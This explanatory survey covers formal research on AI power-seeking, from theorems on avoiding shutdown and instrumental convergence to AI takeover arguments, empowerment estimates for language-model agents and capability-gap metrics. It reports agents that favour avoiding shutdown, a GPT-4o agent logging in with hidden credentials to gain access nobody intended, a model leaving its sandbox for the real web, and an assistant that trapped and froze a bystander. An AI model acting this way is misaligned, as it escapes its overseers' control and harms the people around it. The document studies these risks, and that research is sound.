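Suppose going left leads to shutdown, while going right leads to a choice of two states in which the agent could remain. The rewards 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to these three final states in six ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of them, so an agent that cares about its long-run reward would go right in the other four. With 1,000 states on the right, it would choose shutdown in only one case in 1,001.

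The general proof uses the same kind of swap. If a reward function favours shutdown, swapping shutdown's reward with that of a state on the right produces a reward function that favours going right. So at least half of the rearrangements favour the side with more options, which is what "most" means in the theorems. In Pac-Man, for instance, a player killed by a ghost is stuck in a single "game over" state, while a living player can still reach thousands of others. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most have nothing to do with the game's real score.

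The theorems assume a finite number of states and an agent that observes them fully and acts optimally. The result about shutdown also assumes that the agent maximizes its average reward over an unlimited future. The part of the world with more options must also contain a copy of the part with fewer, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular chance events can prevent this. Turner and Tadepalli later extended the results to agents that are not optimal, provided that the process that selects their behaviour can easily be redirected from one target to another.

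Even under these assumptions, agents do not always go where POWER is highest. In one of the paper's examples, one action leads to a state with POWER of 3/4 and another leads to a state with POWER of 2/3, but the second action is optimal for two-thirds of reward functions. For most goals, the more powerful state is a detour.

Turner and colleagues say that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI systems will seek power. They add that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, whereas the theorems count every rearrangement of a reward function equally.

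### Thorstad's and Gallow's criticisms

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that Bostrom's statement of instrumental convergence conflates the claim that certain things, such as money, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals with the claim that a wide range of agents will pursue them. Thorstad has many uses for money but would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An argument for catastrophe needs what he calls catastrophic goal pursuit, the much stronger claim that many intelligent agents would pursue such things to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity.

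The theorems of Turner and colleagues are about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, and an agent can do both without taking anything from anyone. Their paper also suggests that far-sighted agents will accumulate resources at others' expense, but this is a conjecture.

Thorstad also objects that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design AI systems. If rearranging a good reward function produces many bad ones, designers must use some judgement, but they won't necessarily fail. He calls another difficulty the wise fool problem. The arguments are about agents intelligent enough to overcome humanity, but they rely on simple models of reinforcement learning (training by reward) that psychologists consider inadequate even for modelling human thought.

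*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) extends the criticism to informal arguments. Russell imagined a system that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours to run medical trials. Thorstad gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the same goal and asked whether it would consider doing this. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

This is good evidence that a language model can recognise an atrocity when someone describes one, but weaker evidence about what an agent would do during a long task, when nobody is asking. In his earlier paper, Thorstad separates moral understanding from moral motivation, and allows that someone could argue that superintelligent agents would lack the motivation. He objects that the theorems assume this without argument.

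In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow asks what an agent with randomly selected desires would tend to choose. He finds biases towards choices that leave less to chance and towards preserving the agent's present desires. According to Thorstad, the only other bias is towards preserving options, and none of the three is a bias towards acquiring power.

Gallow also warns that some definitions make it trivial to claim that power is useful. If power means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively without any drawbacks, then of course it is useful. In practice, acquiring power usually takes time, carries risks or rules out other options, and the interesting question is whether agents would accept those drawbacks.

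### Tarsney's sets of lotteries

Tarsney tries to keep what is right in the idea while assuming as little as possible about goals. He defines a lottery as a probability distribution over final outcomes, and an agent's power in a given situation as the set of lotteries it could bring about through its choices. The set grows if the agent gains a new ability.

Tarsney then considers a "random agent", which maximizes its expected utility but whose utilities nobody knows. The distribution of possible utilities must treat all outcomes alike, rule nothing out, and give no probability to complete indifference. He does not assume that utilities are independent or uniformly distributed, both of which the k/(k + 1) formula requires.

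He uses four definitions of when situation A gives more power than situation B, and works out how a random agent would choose between the two:

| Definition | A gives more power than B when | What a random agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A offers every lottery that B offers, and at least one more | Is more likely to choose A (strictly convergent) |
| Interiority | All of B's lotteries lie strictly inside A's set, with room to spare in every direction | Chooses A with probability 1 (absolutely convergent) |
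| Permuted inclusion | Inclusion holds once the outcomes have been relabelled | Is at least as likely to choose A, but sometimes no more likely (weakly convergent) |
| Permuted interiority | Interiority holds once the outcomes have been relabelled | Is more likely to choose A (strictly convergent) |

A new skill that is useful for only one purpose increases power by inclusion. A random agent is more likely to choose the skill, but not certain to, because it might have no use for it. More money or computing resources can increase power by interiority, because they raise the chance of success at almost anything. Relabelling allows comparisons between situations that offer different outcomes, such as a choice between two jobs in Paris and a choice among three in Rome.

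Permuted inclusion is the weakest of the four because an extra option may not make agents more likely to choose the action that offers it. Suppose going up gives three outcomes the probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, while going down offers a choice between 1/3, 1/2, 1/6 and 1/6, 2/3, 1/6. If the first two outcomes swap labels, going down offers the same lottery as going up, plus another. But compared with going up, both of the lotteries for going down only move probability from the first outcome to the second. Agents therefore go up if they prefer the first outcome and down if they prefer the second, and a random agent is equally likely to do either.

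Tarsney argues that these definitions cover several of the instrumental goals Bostrom listed. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and it could usually have had the same one by surviving and doing nothing. Gaining information without using up any resources cannot shrink the set of lotteries an agent can choose from, because the agent can always ignore what it learns.

The results also partly answer Gallow's worry about triviality. If one situation is better than another by interiority, every agent that is not indifferent between all outcomes would accept at least a small risk of something bad to reach it. Tarsney concedes that real choices almost always involve trade-offs, so inclusion and interiority will rarely rank the options. The main exception is an agent with a chance of near-absolute power, because such power ranks above nearly every alternative.

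### Why a single number cannot settle the matter

Tarsney proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of situations and still predict what random agents will choose. His proof works for three or more outcomes, and an example with three schools is enough to illustrate it.

Suppose a town uses a lottery to assign each child to one of three schools. A parent with a veto can rule out one school and then has an even chance of each of the other two. A parent with a priority ticket gets a chosen school with probability 3/5 and each of the others with probability 1/5. Which parent has more power?

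An easily pleased parent thinks two of the schools are fine (utility 1) and the other is terrible (utility 0). The veto guarantees this parent a good school, so it is worth 1. The ticket is worth 3/5 + 1/5 = 4/5. A hard-to-please parent thinks only one school will do. The ticket is worth 3/5 to this parent, and the veto is worth only 1/2.

A random agent will almost certainly choose the veto if nearly all agents are easily pleased, and the ticket if nearly all are hard to please. Both populations satisfy Tarsney's conditions, because neither favours any particular school. A complete ranking has to put one option first or rank them equally, so it will be wrong about at least one of these populations.

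It is still possible to calculate a number for each parent:

| Measure | Veto | Priority ticket |
|---|---|---|
| POWER, with independent uniform utilities | 0.625 | 0.600 |
| POWER, if every parent is hard to please | 0.500 | 0.600 |
| Empowerment | 0.58 bits | 0.21 bits |
| Best chance of getting one particular school | 0.500 | 0.600 |

If the utilities of three schools are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the best, middle and worst average 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Vetoing the worst school gives an average utility of 0.625, halfway between 3/4 and 1/2. Empowerment instead measures how much a parent's choice reduces uncertainty about the outcome. With three equally likely schools, that uncertainty starts at 1.58 bits. Learning which school a parent vetoed reduces it to 1 bit, while learning which school a parent chose with the ticket reduces it to 1.37 bits. The veto therefore gives nearly three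 times as much power by this measure, although a parent set on one school would be better off with the ticket.

POWER at least makes its assumption about goals explicit, as a distribution that anyone can inspect and change, whereas in empowerment the assumption is implicit in the list of states. If the town counted every classroom as a separate outcome, the empowerment figure, in bits, would change even though no parent cared about classrooms.

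The disagreement also arises outside contrived examples. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) compares empowerment with Heitzig and Potham's measure, which is based on success. That measure starts with the probability that a person would achieve each goal in a list if they tried. It applies an exponent of at least 1 to each probability, adds up the results and takes the logarithm. A low exponent favours people with a fair chance of achieving many goals, while a high one favours people who are very likely to achieve a few.

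Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that a high enough score on this measure guarantees some empowerment, but that the reverse does not hold. If someone rewires a lift so that each button goes to the wrong floor, the buttons still determine where the lift goes, so a passenger's empowerment is unchanged. But passengers who press the number of the floor they want will never get there. In simulations of random one-step worlds that left out such cases, the two measures were correlated but agreed on which state was best only about half the time.

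### Estimates for language-model agents

Calculating empowerment exactly requires a complete list of states, which nobody has for the web. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) presents a way to estimate it from records of what an agent read and did. The method measures effective empowerment, which drops the maximum from the formula and uses the actions the agent actually takes. Yang and colleagues illustrate the idea with two agents locked in separate rooms. The one with a key has higher effective empowerment because it can also reach the states outside. Song and colleagues measure how much a single action reveals about a randomly selected later state, and average this over the states the agent visits.

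One method converts each piece of text into a list of numbers, so that two descriptions of the same situation get similar numbers. It then trains neural networks to distinguish what happened later in a run from observations taken from other runs, with and without knowledge of the agent's action. The more that knowing the action helps the networks, the more influence the action had. In small text-based grids and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where influence can be calculated directly, the estimates correlated well with the true values (0.80 to 0.94, where 1 means identical rankings).

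In these games, effective empowerment depended heavily on the instruction to reason step by step before acting. When Song and colleagues removed it, effective empowerment fell from 0.19 bits to 0.01 in the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 in the puzzle. The agents also fell further short of the theoretical maximum when the grid had more boxes or the puzzle more disks, even though the rules stayed the same.

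Song and colleagues then tested four models on WebArena, a set of simulated websites where agents carry out tasks such as finding the price range of a printer. Of the three OpenAI models, GPT-4o had the highest estimated empowerment, between 0.46 and 0.71 bits depending on the site. GPT-4o-mini ranged from 0.36 to 0.50 bits, and o3 from 0.36 to 0.55. On three of the four sites, empowerment rose with the models' average reward, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. Empowerment and reward were not related this way on the shopping site, perhaps because its tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on navigating the site. Across all sixteen combinations of model and site, the correlation was only 0.39.

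The choice of reward also affects the estimate, because Song and colleagues gave less credit for successes that took more steps. On the Reddit-like site, o3 completed slightly more tasks than GPT-4o (18 of 105 versus 15 of 106), but its estimated empowerment was lower (0.39 bits versus 0.71). All of these models date from 2024 or 2025, so the results are weak evidence about newer ones.

High scores sometimes had nothing to do with skill. On the same site, Alibaba's model Qwen2.5-32B left the simulation in about 40 percent of its attempts, often for the real Reddit. This gave it a wide range of pages to visit and a fairly high empowerment score, but it did badly at the tasks. In a separate customer-service test, empowerment rose with model size on airline tasks, from 0.59 to 0.71 to 0.74 bits. On retail tasks, where every model failed more than 90 percent of the time, the smaller models had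 higher empowerment scores. They invented many different invalid commands, and the method counted the resulting variety of error messages as influence.

In the experiment closest to the worry about power-seeking, Song and colleagues changed a shop's administration site so that the agent had to find the login details on a hidden page and type them in. GPT-4o, given a memory of its previous step, logged in on 137 of 182 attempts, while GPT-4o-mini never did. Typing valid login details scored 0.27 bits on average and typing invalid ones scored −0.09. (True mutual information can't be negative, but the estimates can.) Logging in gave the model permission to do more without making it more skilful. Song and colleagues suggest that monitors could look for such jumps in the score to catch an agent gaining access that nobody meant it to have. The signal came mainly from the password, since the difference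 between valid and invalid usernames was not statistically significant.

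## When one agent's gain in power is another's loss

POWER and empowerment, as defined so far, describe what one agent can do. Neither implies anything about what happens to other agents when that agent gains power, which arguments about AI risk also need to establish. The philosopher Adam Bales says in *AI takeover and human disempowerment* (2024) that writers on AI takeover have mostly tried to show that AI systems might gain vast power, and have neglected whether people would lose power as a result.

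### An argument that changes the meaning of "power"

One short argument starts from the premise that whenever one party gains power, another loses it. AI systems will gain power, so others will lose it, and those others will probably include people.

Bales objects that "power" changes meaning between the two premises. The first premise is plausible for power-over, which requires someone to be subject to it. But a basketball coach who decides on training and positions, with the team's consent and for its benefit, has power over the players without disempowering them, so Bales restricts the point to illegitimate power. The second premise rests on instrumental convergence, which concerns power-to, meaning money, technology and whatever else helps with many different goals. One agent can gain power-to without anyone else losing it. A researcher who cures cancer may get rich, but her patients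 also gain, because they can do more when they are well. Both premises could therefore be true even if people lose nothing.

Bales also avoids calling power "zero-sum". Gains and losses can add up to zero only if they are measured in the same unit, and it is hard to think of one that would measure both an employer's control over a worker and the worker's lost free evenings.

He offers two ways to repair the argument. One is to show that AI systems would seek power over people as a means to power-to. They might want human labour, or to stop people from switching them off or building a rival. This repair requires AI systems that are strong enough to control people but still weak enough to find them useful or threatening. It also works best if force serves an AI system better than trade. Even then, people might lose fairly little, because an AI system could get human labour by paying wages and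 protect itself by restricting a few dangerous technologies, much as governments already do.

The other repair is to show that an AI system can harm people directly by acquiring or using power-to. A new mining technique can leave everyone with more metal, but an agent that takes the ore nearest the surface leaves less for the rest. Bales quotes the sociologist Heinrich Popitz, who observed that someone who plants trees or "poisons forests" decides what later generations will have to live with. Such effects don't require anyone's obedience. An AI system could also have a use for the land people live on whether or not those people are useful or dangerous to it, so this repair does not depend on a middle range of capability.

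How much people would lose depends largely on what Bales calls the scope of the system's goals. A trading system might aim only to advise, within the next minute, on whether to buy one share. It would need few resources and have no reason to acquire more. A system that aims to make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how, could always use more. Bales considers it an open empirical question whether AI systems will have goals of the second kind. He adds that many modest systems could together strip people of what they need, as locusts strip a field.

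In one of Bales's scenarios, people keep most of the Earth's resources while AI systems take over the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilization there. People could still run a flourishing society, but they would have no say in most of what civilization was doing. Bales calls this disenfranchisement, and leaves somewhat open whether it counts as losing power. The people in this scenario can do everything they could do before, but their share of total capability has fallen sharply.

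Bales concludes that the case for radical disempowerment is relatively strong if AI systems are far more capable than people, have very broad goals and pursue power without limit, but he thinks the existing arguments for those assumptions are speculative.

### When everyone can get their way

Tarsney gives an example in which nobody's power reduces anyone else's. A group of friends are ordering a pizza. They all prefer mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so meek that if any one of them suggested something else, the others would go along with it. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, so each of the friends has absolute power over the pizza.

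Each friend's power to choose any topping depends on the others deferring, just as the dam operator's power to flood the town depends on her crew obeying. If two friends insisted on different pizzas at once, at least one would lose that power. Tarsney thinks power must be at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and will not defer, because one agent can get a result only if the others lack the power to prevent it. He leaves it to others to work out exactly when this holds.

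Jacob Stavrianos and Alex Turner had already proved a result about the extreme case, in which the agents' interests are completely opposed. Stavrianos and Turner (2021), in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, define a player's POWER as the best result the player could expect if everyone else kept to their present strategies, averaged over the goals the player might have:

POWER_i(σ) = the average over i's goals of [the maximum over i's actions of i's expected reward, given σ_−i]

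Here σ is the list of everyone's strategies, and σ_−i is the same list without player i. A game is constant-sum if the players' rewards always add up to the same total, c, whatever they do. Stavrianos and Turner prove that in such a game

POWER_1(σ) + POWER_2(σ) + … + POWER_n(σ) ≥ c

The two sides are equal exactly when the strategies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning no player could do better by changing only their own strategy.

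A player's best reply earns at least as much expected reward as their current strategy, so each player's POWER is at least as large as their expected reward. These rewards add up to c, so the POWERs add up to at least c. If the POWERs add up to exactly c, no player can do better by changing strategy, which is the definition of an equilibrium.

### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. Anna wins if the sides match and Ben wins if they differ. If a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, the rewards always add up to 1. Each player's only goal is to win, so there is no need to average over goals.

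| Anna's strategy | Ben's strategy | Anna's POWER | Ben's POWER | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses the coin | Tosses the coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Always heads | Tosses the coin | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Always heads | Always tails | 1 | 1 | 2 |

If both toss their coins, neither can win more than half the time, and the game is at equilibrium. If Anna always shows heads while Ben keeps tossing, Ben could win every round by always showing tails, so his POWER is 1. Anna cannot predict Ben's tosses, so her POWER stays at 0.5. In the last row, Ben wins every round, but Anna could win every round instead by switching to tails.

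The extra 0.5 in the second row is what Ben could gain by playing better. In general, the sum exceeds c by the total amount that the players are failing to collect. If Anna goes back to tossing her coin, Ben's POWER falls from 1 to 0.5 while hers stays the same. Stavrianos writes that a player who improves has no more POWER than before, but the opponents have less, because they can no longer take advantage of the player's mistakes. His example is a chess game between two beginners who play so badly that an optimal strategy would easily beat either of them. Both therefore have the power to win, although only one of them can.

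Stavrianos takes this to suggest that power becomes scarcer as agents become more capable. The result surprised Turner, who had expected the total to be constant however people played. One reader, Adam Shimi, found the result obvious until he noticed that the definition holds everyone else's play fixed. Another, Daniel Kokotajlo, disliked the implication that a group has more power the worse its members play, and suggested using each player's share of the total instead. Turner replied that this would force the total to be constant when it really varies, and that ordinary intuitions about power may be wrong here.

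A more serious problem for arguments about capability gaps is that the measure counts replies that players may be unable to find. In the second row of the table, Ben has twice Anna's POWER but wins only half the rounds, because he hasn't noticed that she always shows heads. Similarly, if a novice played chess against a strong program with one hidden weakness, her POWER would include the moves that exploit it, even if she would never find them. The definition measures how exploitable each player's strategy is, but it treats all players as equally good at exploiting the others, and a real gap in capability is partly a difference in that skill.

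Turner first considered defining power as the ability to enforce one's will against everyone else's best efforts, which is close to Max Weber's definition. By that standard, Anna and Ben each have a power of 0.5 regardless of how they play, because either can guarantee 0.5 by tossing a coin. So this definition doesn't capture the difference between them either.

Outside constant-sum games, Stavrianos and Turner only conjecture that one player's gain in power tends to come at another's expense. They expect the effect to depend on how far the players' goals agree, and suspect that when all players have identical rewards, each has as much POWER as in their best case. A change to the coin game shows that the players must also coordinate to have that much. Suppose Anna and Ben both win whenever the coins match. If both always show heads, each has a POWER of 1. If both toss their coins, each has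 only 0.5, but neither can do better by changing strategy alone, so this is also an equilibrium.

In both games, Anna gives Ben more POWER by always showing heads instead of tossing her coin, because he knows what to expect. Being predictable is a mistake when they are opponents, but she has good reason to do it when they are partners.

### An AI system and a human who cannot adapt

In *Instrumental convergence*, Edouard Harris and Simon Suo (2022) describe experiments with two agents that move around a grid and have a very large gap in capability. One stands for a human and the other for a powerful AI system. The human agent learns first, while the AI agent moves at random like a part of nature. Harris and Suo then freeze what the human agent has learned and let the AI agent find the best possible response to it. They repeat this for many pairs of goals and define each agent's POWER as the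 reward it can expect from a given starting position, averaged over those pairs.

Unlike Stavrianos and Turner's definition, this one counts only what the human agent's old habits actually earn in a world that now contains an optimized AI agent, and ignores better replies the human might have made. Freezing the human's habits represents the assumption that AI systems will learn so much faster than people that people will seem to stand still. It also avoids the problem that a game can have several equilibria, and it is unclear which one should determine each agent's POWER.

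On a 3×3 grid, the two agents have 9 × 9 = 81 joint positions. Harris and Suo give each agent a random reward between 0 and 1 for every joint position, so each agent's reward depends on where both stand. They then calculate the correlation between the two agents' POWER across these positions to see whether positions that give one agent more POWER also give the other more.

In this set-up, agents with identical goals always receive the same reward at the same time, so their POWER is identical everywhere and the correlation is 1. The human agent even benefits more from the freedom of movement of the more capable AI agent than from its own. The human agent's POWER is 0.921 when it is in a corner and the AI agent is in the centre, but 0.914 when they swap places.

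When the goals are independent, meaning that one agent's rewards give no information about the other's, the correlation falls to about −0.5. The human agent now has the most POWER when it is in the centre and the AI agent is in a corner. The AI agent also has the most POWER in the centre, but the human agent's position hardly affects that POWER, apparently because the AI agent can exploit the human's fixed habits from almost anywhere. Harris and Suo call this pattern "instrumental misalignment-by-default". To see how much agreement between goals would remove it, they gave the agents identical goals in some fraction of cases and independent goals in the rest. The correlation reached zero when that fraction was about 0.2, though the figure depends on this way of mixing goals.

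The agents' goals are independent only in the sense that they are statistically unrelated. Both goals concern the positions of both agents, much as two housemates might have unrelated opinions about where all the furniture should go, including each other's. If each agent cared only about its own position, and they could pass through each other as they can in this experiment, neither could affect the other and the correlation would be zero. The experiment therefore shows competition between agents whose unrelated goals concern a shared world. Many real goals do, but others, such as two people's tastes in music, mostly don't.

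Harris and Suo repeated the experiment with independent goals in a maze of 31 cells. They varied how far ahead the agents looked and whether both could occupy the same cell:

| | Agents can share a cell | Agents cannot share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted agents (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted agents (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

All four correlations between the agents' POWER are negative, but banning the agents from sharing a cell makes the correlation less negative for short-sighted agents and more negative for far-sighted ones. Under the ban, short-sighted agents get in each other's way when they stand side by side, so both have less POWER there. This gives them a small common interest in avoiding each other, which makes their correlation less negative.

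Far-sighted agents have more to compete over. A well-placed AI agent can trap the human agent in the dead-end corridor at the upper right of the maze. The AI agent's POWER is highest in exactly the positions where it can do this, and the human agent's POWER there is very low. The AI agent probably gains because its rewards depend on both agents' positions, so keeping the human in one place gives it more control over the combination. Harris and Suo report anecdotally, without the data, that signs of this blocking option appeared rather suddenly once γ rose above about 0.9.

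They describe their results as existence proofs based on anecdotal examples, and say they are still far from characterizing the phenomenon. The random rewards are uniform, whereas real rewards are often sparse, and a few matter far more than the rest. In early tests, changing how the AI agent moved during the human's training also affected the results fairly strongly. Harris has agreed that the set-up suits a distant limiting case better than a period in which people and AI systems are both still adapting. Some of the human agent's loss comes from its inability to adapt, since the best reply to the AI agent would always earn at least as much as its fixed habits. The experiments don't show how much of the loss would remain if the human agent could learn.

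### Helping one person at another's expense

An AI system can also reduce one person's power while trying to help another. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), Yang, Cakmak and colleagues study grid worlds called Disempower-Grid, each with three agents. A user and a bystander walk to their own goals, and when either reaches one, a new goal appears elsewhere. The third agent, an assistant, moves boxes. It doesn't know either person's goals, and learns to maximize the user's effective empowerment, which is how much the user's actions influence where things end up. The bystander's empowerment plays no part in its training.

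In one layout, the user starts in a corner behind boxes, and the only way past is a narrow hallway. The assistant learns to free the user by pushing a box to the right, which shuts the bystander in. The assistant could have helped the user just as much by stepping aside, so the user gained nothing from the bystander's loss. It could also have pulled the box back afterwards, but nothing in its training gave it a reason to.

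Yang and colleagues found similar results when the assistant could push boxes but not pull them, and when it had no body and could move any box on the grid. In another version, the assistant could also freeze the bystander for four steps. It did this more and more often during training, although its only objective was still to empower the user.

The first version of the study tested 110 variations of the push-and-pull layout, which differed in where the goals and a key were placed. The assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway and kept the assistant from pushing the box across. The harm came from the shape of the space and what the assistant could do with it, so it could occur even if the user and the bystander did not want the same thing. The revised version covers many more automatically generated layouts and finds disempowerment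 in 27 to 96 percent of them, depending on the conditions. On the same layouts, the rate still varied greatly with the assistant's objective, and more capable assistants did not always do more harm.

The revised version also contains a theorem about when this happens. Call an action a trade-off if it increases the user's present and future empowerment but reduces the bystander's, compared with a reference assistant such as one that acts at random. Suppose the trained assistant chooses such actions more often than the reference assistant does, by a total of η over a run. If each one costs the bystander at least δ, and everything else the assistant does gives back at most ε, then the bystander must lose overall whenever

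η × δ > ε

For example, ten extra trade-offs that each cause a loss of 0.3 bits outweigh any benefits of up to 2 bits, if we ignore η, which discounts later actions. This amounts to little more than saying that losses larger than gains leave a net loss. It is useful mainly because it holds even without hostility or any conflict between the two people's goals. Only the experiments can show how often an assistant will choose trade-offs.

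One obvious remedy is to train the assistant to maximize the sum of both people's empowerment. In the 106 layouts where the original assistant did harm, this joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander also reached more goals, but the user reached significantly fewer than with an assistant that served only them, perhaps because the assistant divided its efforts between two people. Yang and colleagues doubt that this counts as good assistance, and point out that with many bystanders the assistant would have to know what actions each of them could take. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) goes further, proposing that AI systems gently maximize a combined measure of human power, so that nobody would be a mere bystander. How well this would protect any one person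 depends on how the measure combines everyone's power.

The experiments are simplified in two ways that limit how far their results generalize. Yang and colleagues designed the original layouts by hand, with a bottleneck that only one agent could pass at a time, and they acknowledge that open spaces may not produce the effect. Their bystanders also never learn to respond, whereas a person who kept getting shut in a hallway would presumably complain or take a different route.

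### Measuring one agent's power over another

None of these measures directly answers the question of how badly one particular agent could hurt another. Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, propose one that does. They define the power of agent j over agent i as the most that j could reduce i's expected total reward by changing a single action:

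power of j over i = (i's expected reward if j acts as usual) − (i's expected reward if j chooses the worst action for i)

After that one action, j goes back to its usual behaviour.

They illustrate this with a game in which each player chooses X, Y or Z. A player who chooses X gets 3, or nothing if the other player attacks with Z. A player who chooses Y gets 2 whatever the other does.

| Your choice | Your reward normally | Your reward if the other attacks | The other's power over you |
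|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Y | 2 | 2 | 0 |

An attacker also gets nothing, so a sensible partner would never attack. Li and Dennis are concerned with partners that break down, come under a hacker's control or acquire different incentives. They suggest subtracting λ times the partner's power over the agent from the agent's reward. X is then worth 3 − 3λ and Y is still worth 2, so the agent should choose Y, the safe option, if λ is greater than 1/3.

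In this game, the total power the players have over each other depends on what they choose. If both choose X, each has a power of 3 over the other. If both choose Y, neither has any, and each gives up a reward of 1. Bales's premise that power over others always has someone subject to it is true here, but both players are subject to it at once, and both can escape it.

The measure also distinguishes having power over someone from harming them. In another of Li and Dennis's examples, every action one player can take lowers the other player's score by the same 10 points. By Li and Dennis's definition, the first player has no power, because their choice of action makes no difference. Dahl's measure makes the same distinction.

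Li and Dennis tested their penalty in a simulated kitchen where two cooks make soup, one with tomatoes and the other with onions. Each has a private pot, and they share a closer one in the middle. If one of them uses the shared pot, they can make nine soups in the time available, but the other can ruin a soup by adding the wrong ingredient. If both use their private pots, they make eight. Cooks trained only on the number of soups chose the faster arrangement. Cooks trained with a penalty of λ = 0.25 gave up about 10 percent of the reward, and each cook's power over the other fell by about 60 percent.

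In a more dangerous version, the ingredients are chemicals, and a wrong mixture causes an explosion with a penalty of 100,000 points. The better of the two training methods reduced each agent's power over the other from an average of well over 100,000 to less than 150, and the agents again gave up about a tenth of their reward. The other method, which trained agents by occasionally making their partners misbehave, did not reliably remove the danger. With λ set at 0.0001, partners misbehaved so rarely in training that the agents had little chance to learn from it.

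These tests involve only agents that share a reward, so they concern accidents and sabotage within a team more than conflicts of interest. The measure also counts only harm that a single wrong action can cause. If the dam operator had to turn two keys in sequence to open the gates, she would have no power over the town by this definition until she had turned the first.

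## Measuring the gap between agents

Li and Dennis could calculate one agent's power over another because they had designed the games and knew every reward. Nobody has that information about two companies, or about a government and an AI system. People have to use contests, test scores or counts of resources to estimate how far one agent is ahead of another. These measures can give different results for which agent is ahead and whether its lead is growing.

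### Is the gap growing?

Suppose two AI agents do clerical work. In the first year, the leader gets 75 percent of individual steps right and the follower gets 50 percent right. A year later, the leader has improved to 99 percent and the follower to 90 percent.

| Measure of the gap | First year | Second year | The gap is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in success rates | 25 points | 9 points | Shrinking |
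| Ratio of success rates | 1.5 | 1.1 | Shrinking |
| Ratio of failure rates | 2 | 10 | Growing |
| Difference in success on a 20-step job | 0.3 points | 70 points | Growing |

The last row assumes that a job succeeds only if every step is right, and that mistakes are independent. Under these assumptions, both agents fail at almost every job in the first year. In the second year, the leader finishes 82 percent of its jobs (0.99^20) and the follower finishes 12 percent (0.9^20). An employer who checks each step would care most about the first row, while one who hands over whole jobs would care about the last.

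The answer also depends on which tasks count. Suppose a burglar is 10 points better than a security firm at each of four skills. The firm then catches up on three of them, but his lead at picking locks grows to 30 points. His average lead has fallen from 10 points to 7.5, yet the firm's clients are probably less safe, because he only needs one way in. The average matters more to someone choosing an all-purpose assistant.

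Testing a model also misses differences in resources. If two law firms license the same AI model, a test of the model will show no gap between them, even if one firm can afford only a single copy and the other runs 1,000. Capability depends partly on an agent's resources, so a measure of it would have to count the extra copies. Testing the model alone is still useful for predicting what the poorer firm could do with a bigger budget.

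### Elo ratings

The physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised a rating system for chess players that AI researchers now use to rank models. If one player's rating is D points higher than another's, the higher-rated player's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

In the Elo rating system, a lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 0.76, a lead of 400 gives 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 0.99, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 1/2. *ArtifactArena* (2026), which ranks AI models by pitting the things they build against each other in games, describes a 400-point gap as odds of 10 to 1. Each further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten.

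Elo ratings have no natural zero. *ArtifactArena* sets the average at 1000, while *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) centres its scale on 1500 and notes that only differences are meaningful. A player rated 2000 is therefore not twice as good as one rated 1000. They also don't measure the level of capability, because if every player in a group improves equally, their ratings stay the same.

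Very large gaps are hard to measure this way. A player who wins every game would have an infinite rating if ratings depended only on results. *ArtifactArena* avoids this by assuming in advance that extreme ratings are unlikely, so the size of a very large lead partly reflects that assumption.

Ratings also depend on who plays whom. *CHSM8* (2026), which presents a chess program that follows written instructions about style, gives ratings calculated in two ways. The first uses only a program's score against a weakened version of the chess engine Stockfish, whose rating is set at 2000. A program that scores 25 percent against it gets 2000 + 400 × log10(0.25/0.75), or about 1809. The second fits every player's rating together, using all 64,746 games. It raised the ratings of the paper's own models by about 115 points, enough to turn an even match into one with an expected score of 0.66. It also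 placed two of them above the weakened Stockfish.

Using a single rating also assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A will beat C even more reliably. Suppose that, as in rock, paper, scissors, each of three programs always beats one of the others and always loses to the third. All three get the same rating, so the formula predicts even matches, although every match is one-sided.

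### Time horizons and composite indices

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The AI evaluator METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to the model. It then fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. A model with a 16-hour horizon may finish a task that takes a person 16 hours in minutes, but it can't necessarily do everything a person could do in two working days.

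Hours have a true zero, so it makes sense to compare horizons by their ratio as well as their difference. If the leader's horizon grows from 4 hours to 16 while the follower's grows from 1 hour to 8, the difference rises from 3 hours to 8 but the ratio falls from 4 to 2. If horizons double every six months, the follower's lag also falls, from a year to six months. It is less clear that a model with twice the horizon is twice as capable, because doubling a task's length from one month to two may add a different kind of difficulty than doubling it from one minute to two.

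The 50 percent threshold matters too. A simple version of the curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's horizon and b is how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Suppose model A has a horizon of 8 hours with b = 1, and model B has a horizon of 10 hours with b = 0.5. B is ahead at the usual threshold. But if users need an 80 percent chance of success, A can handle tasks of up to 2 hours, while B can handle only those up to about 38 minutes.

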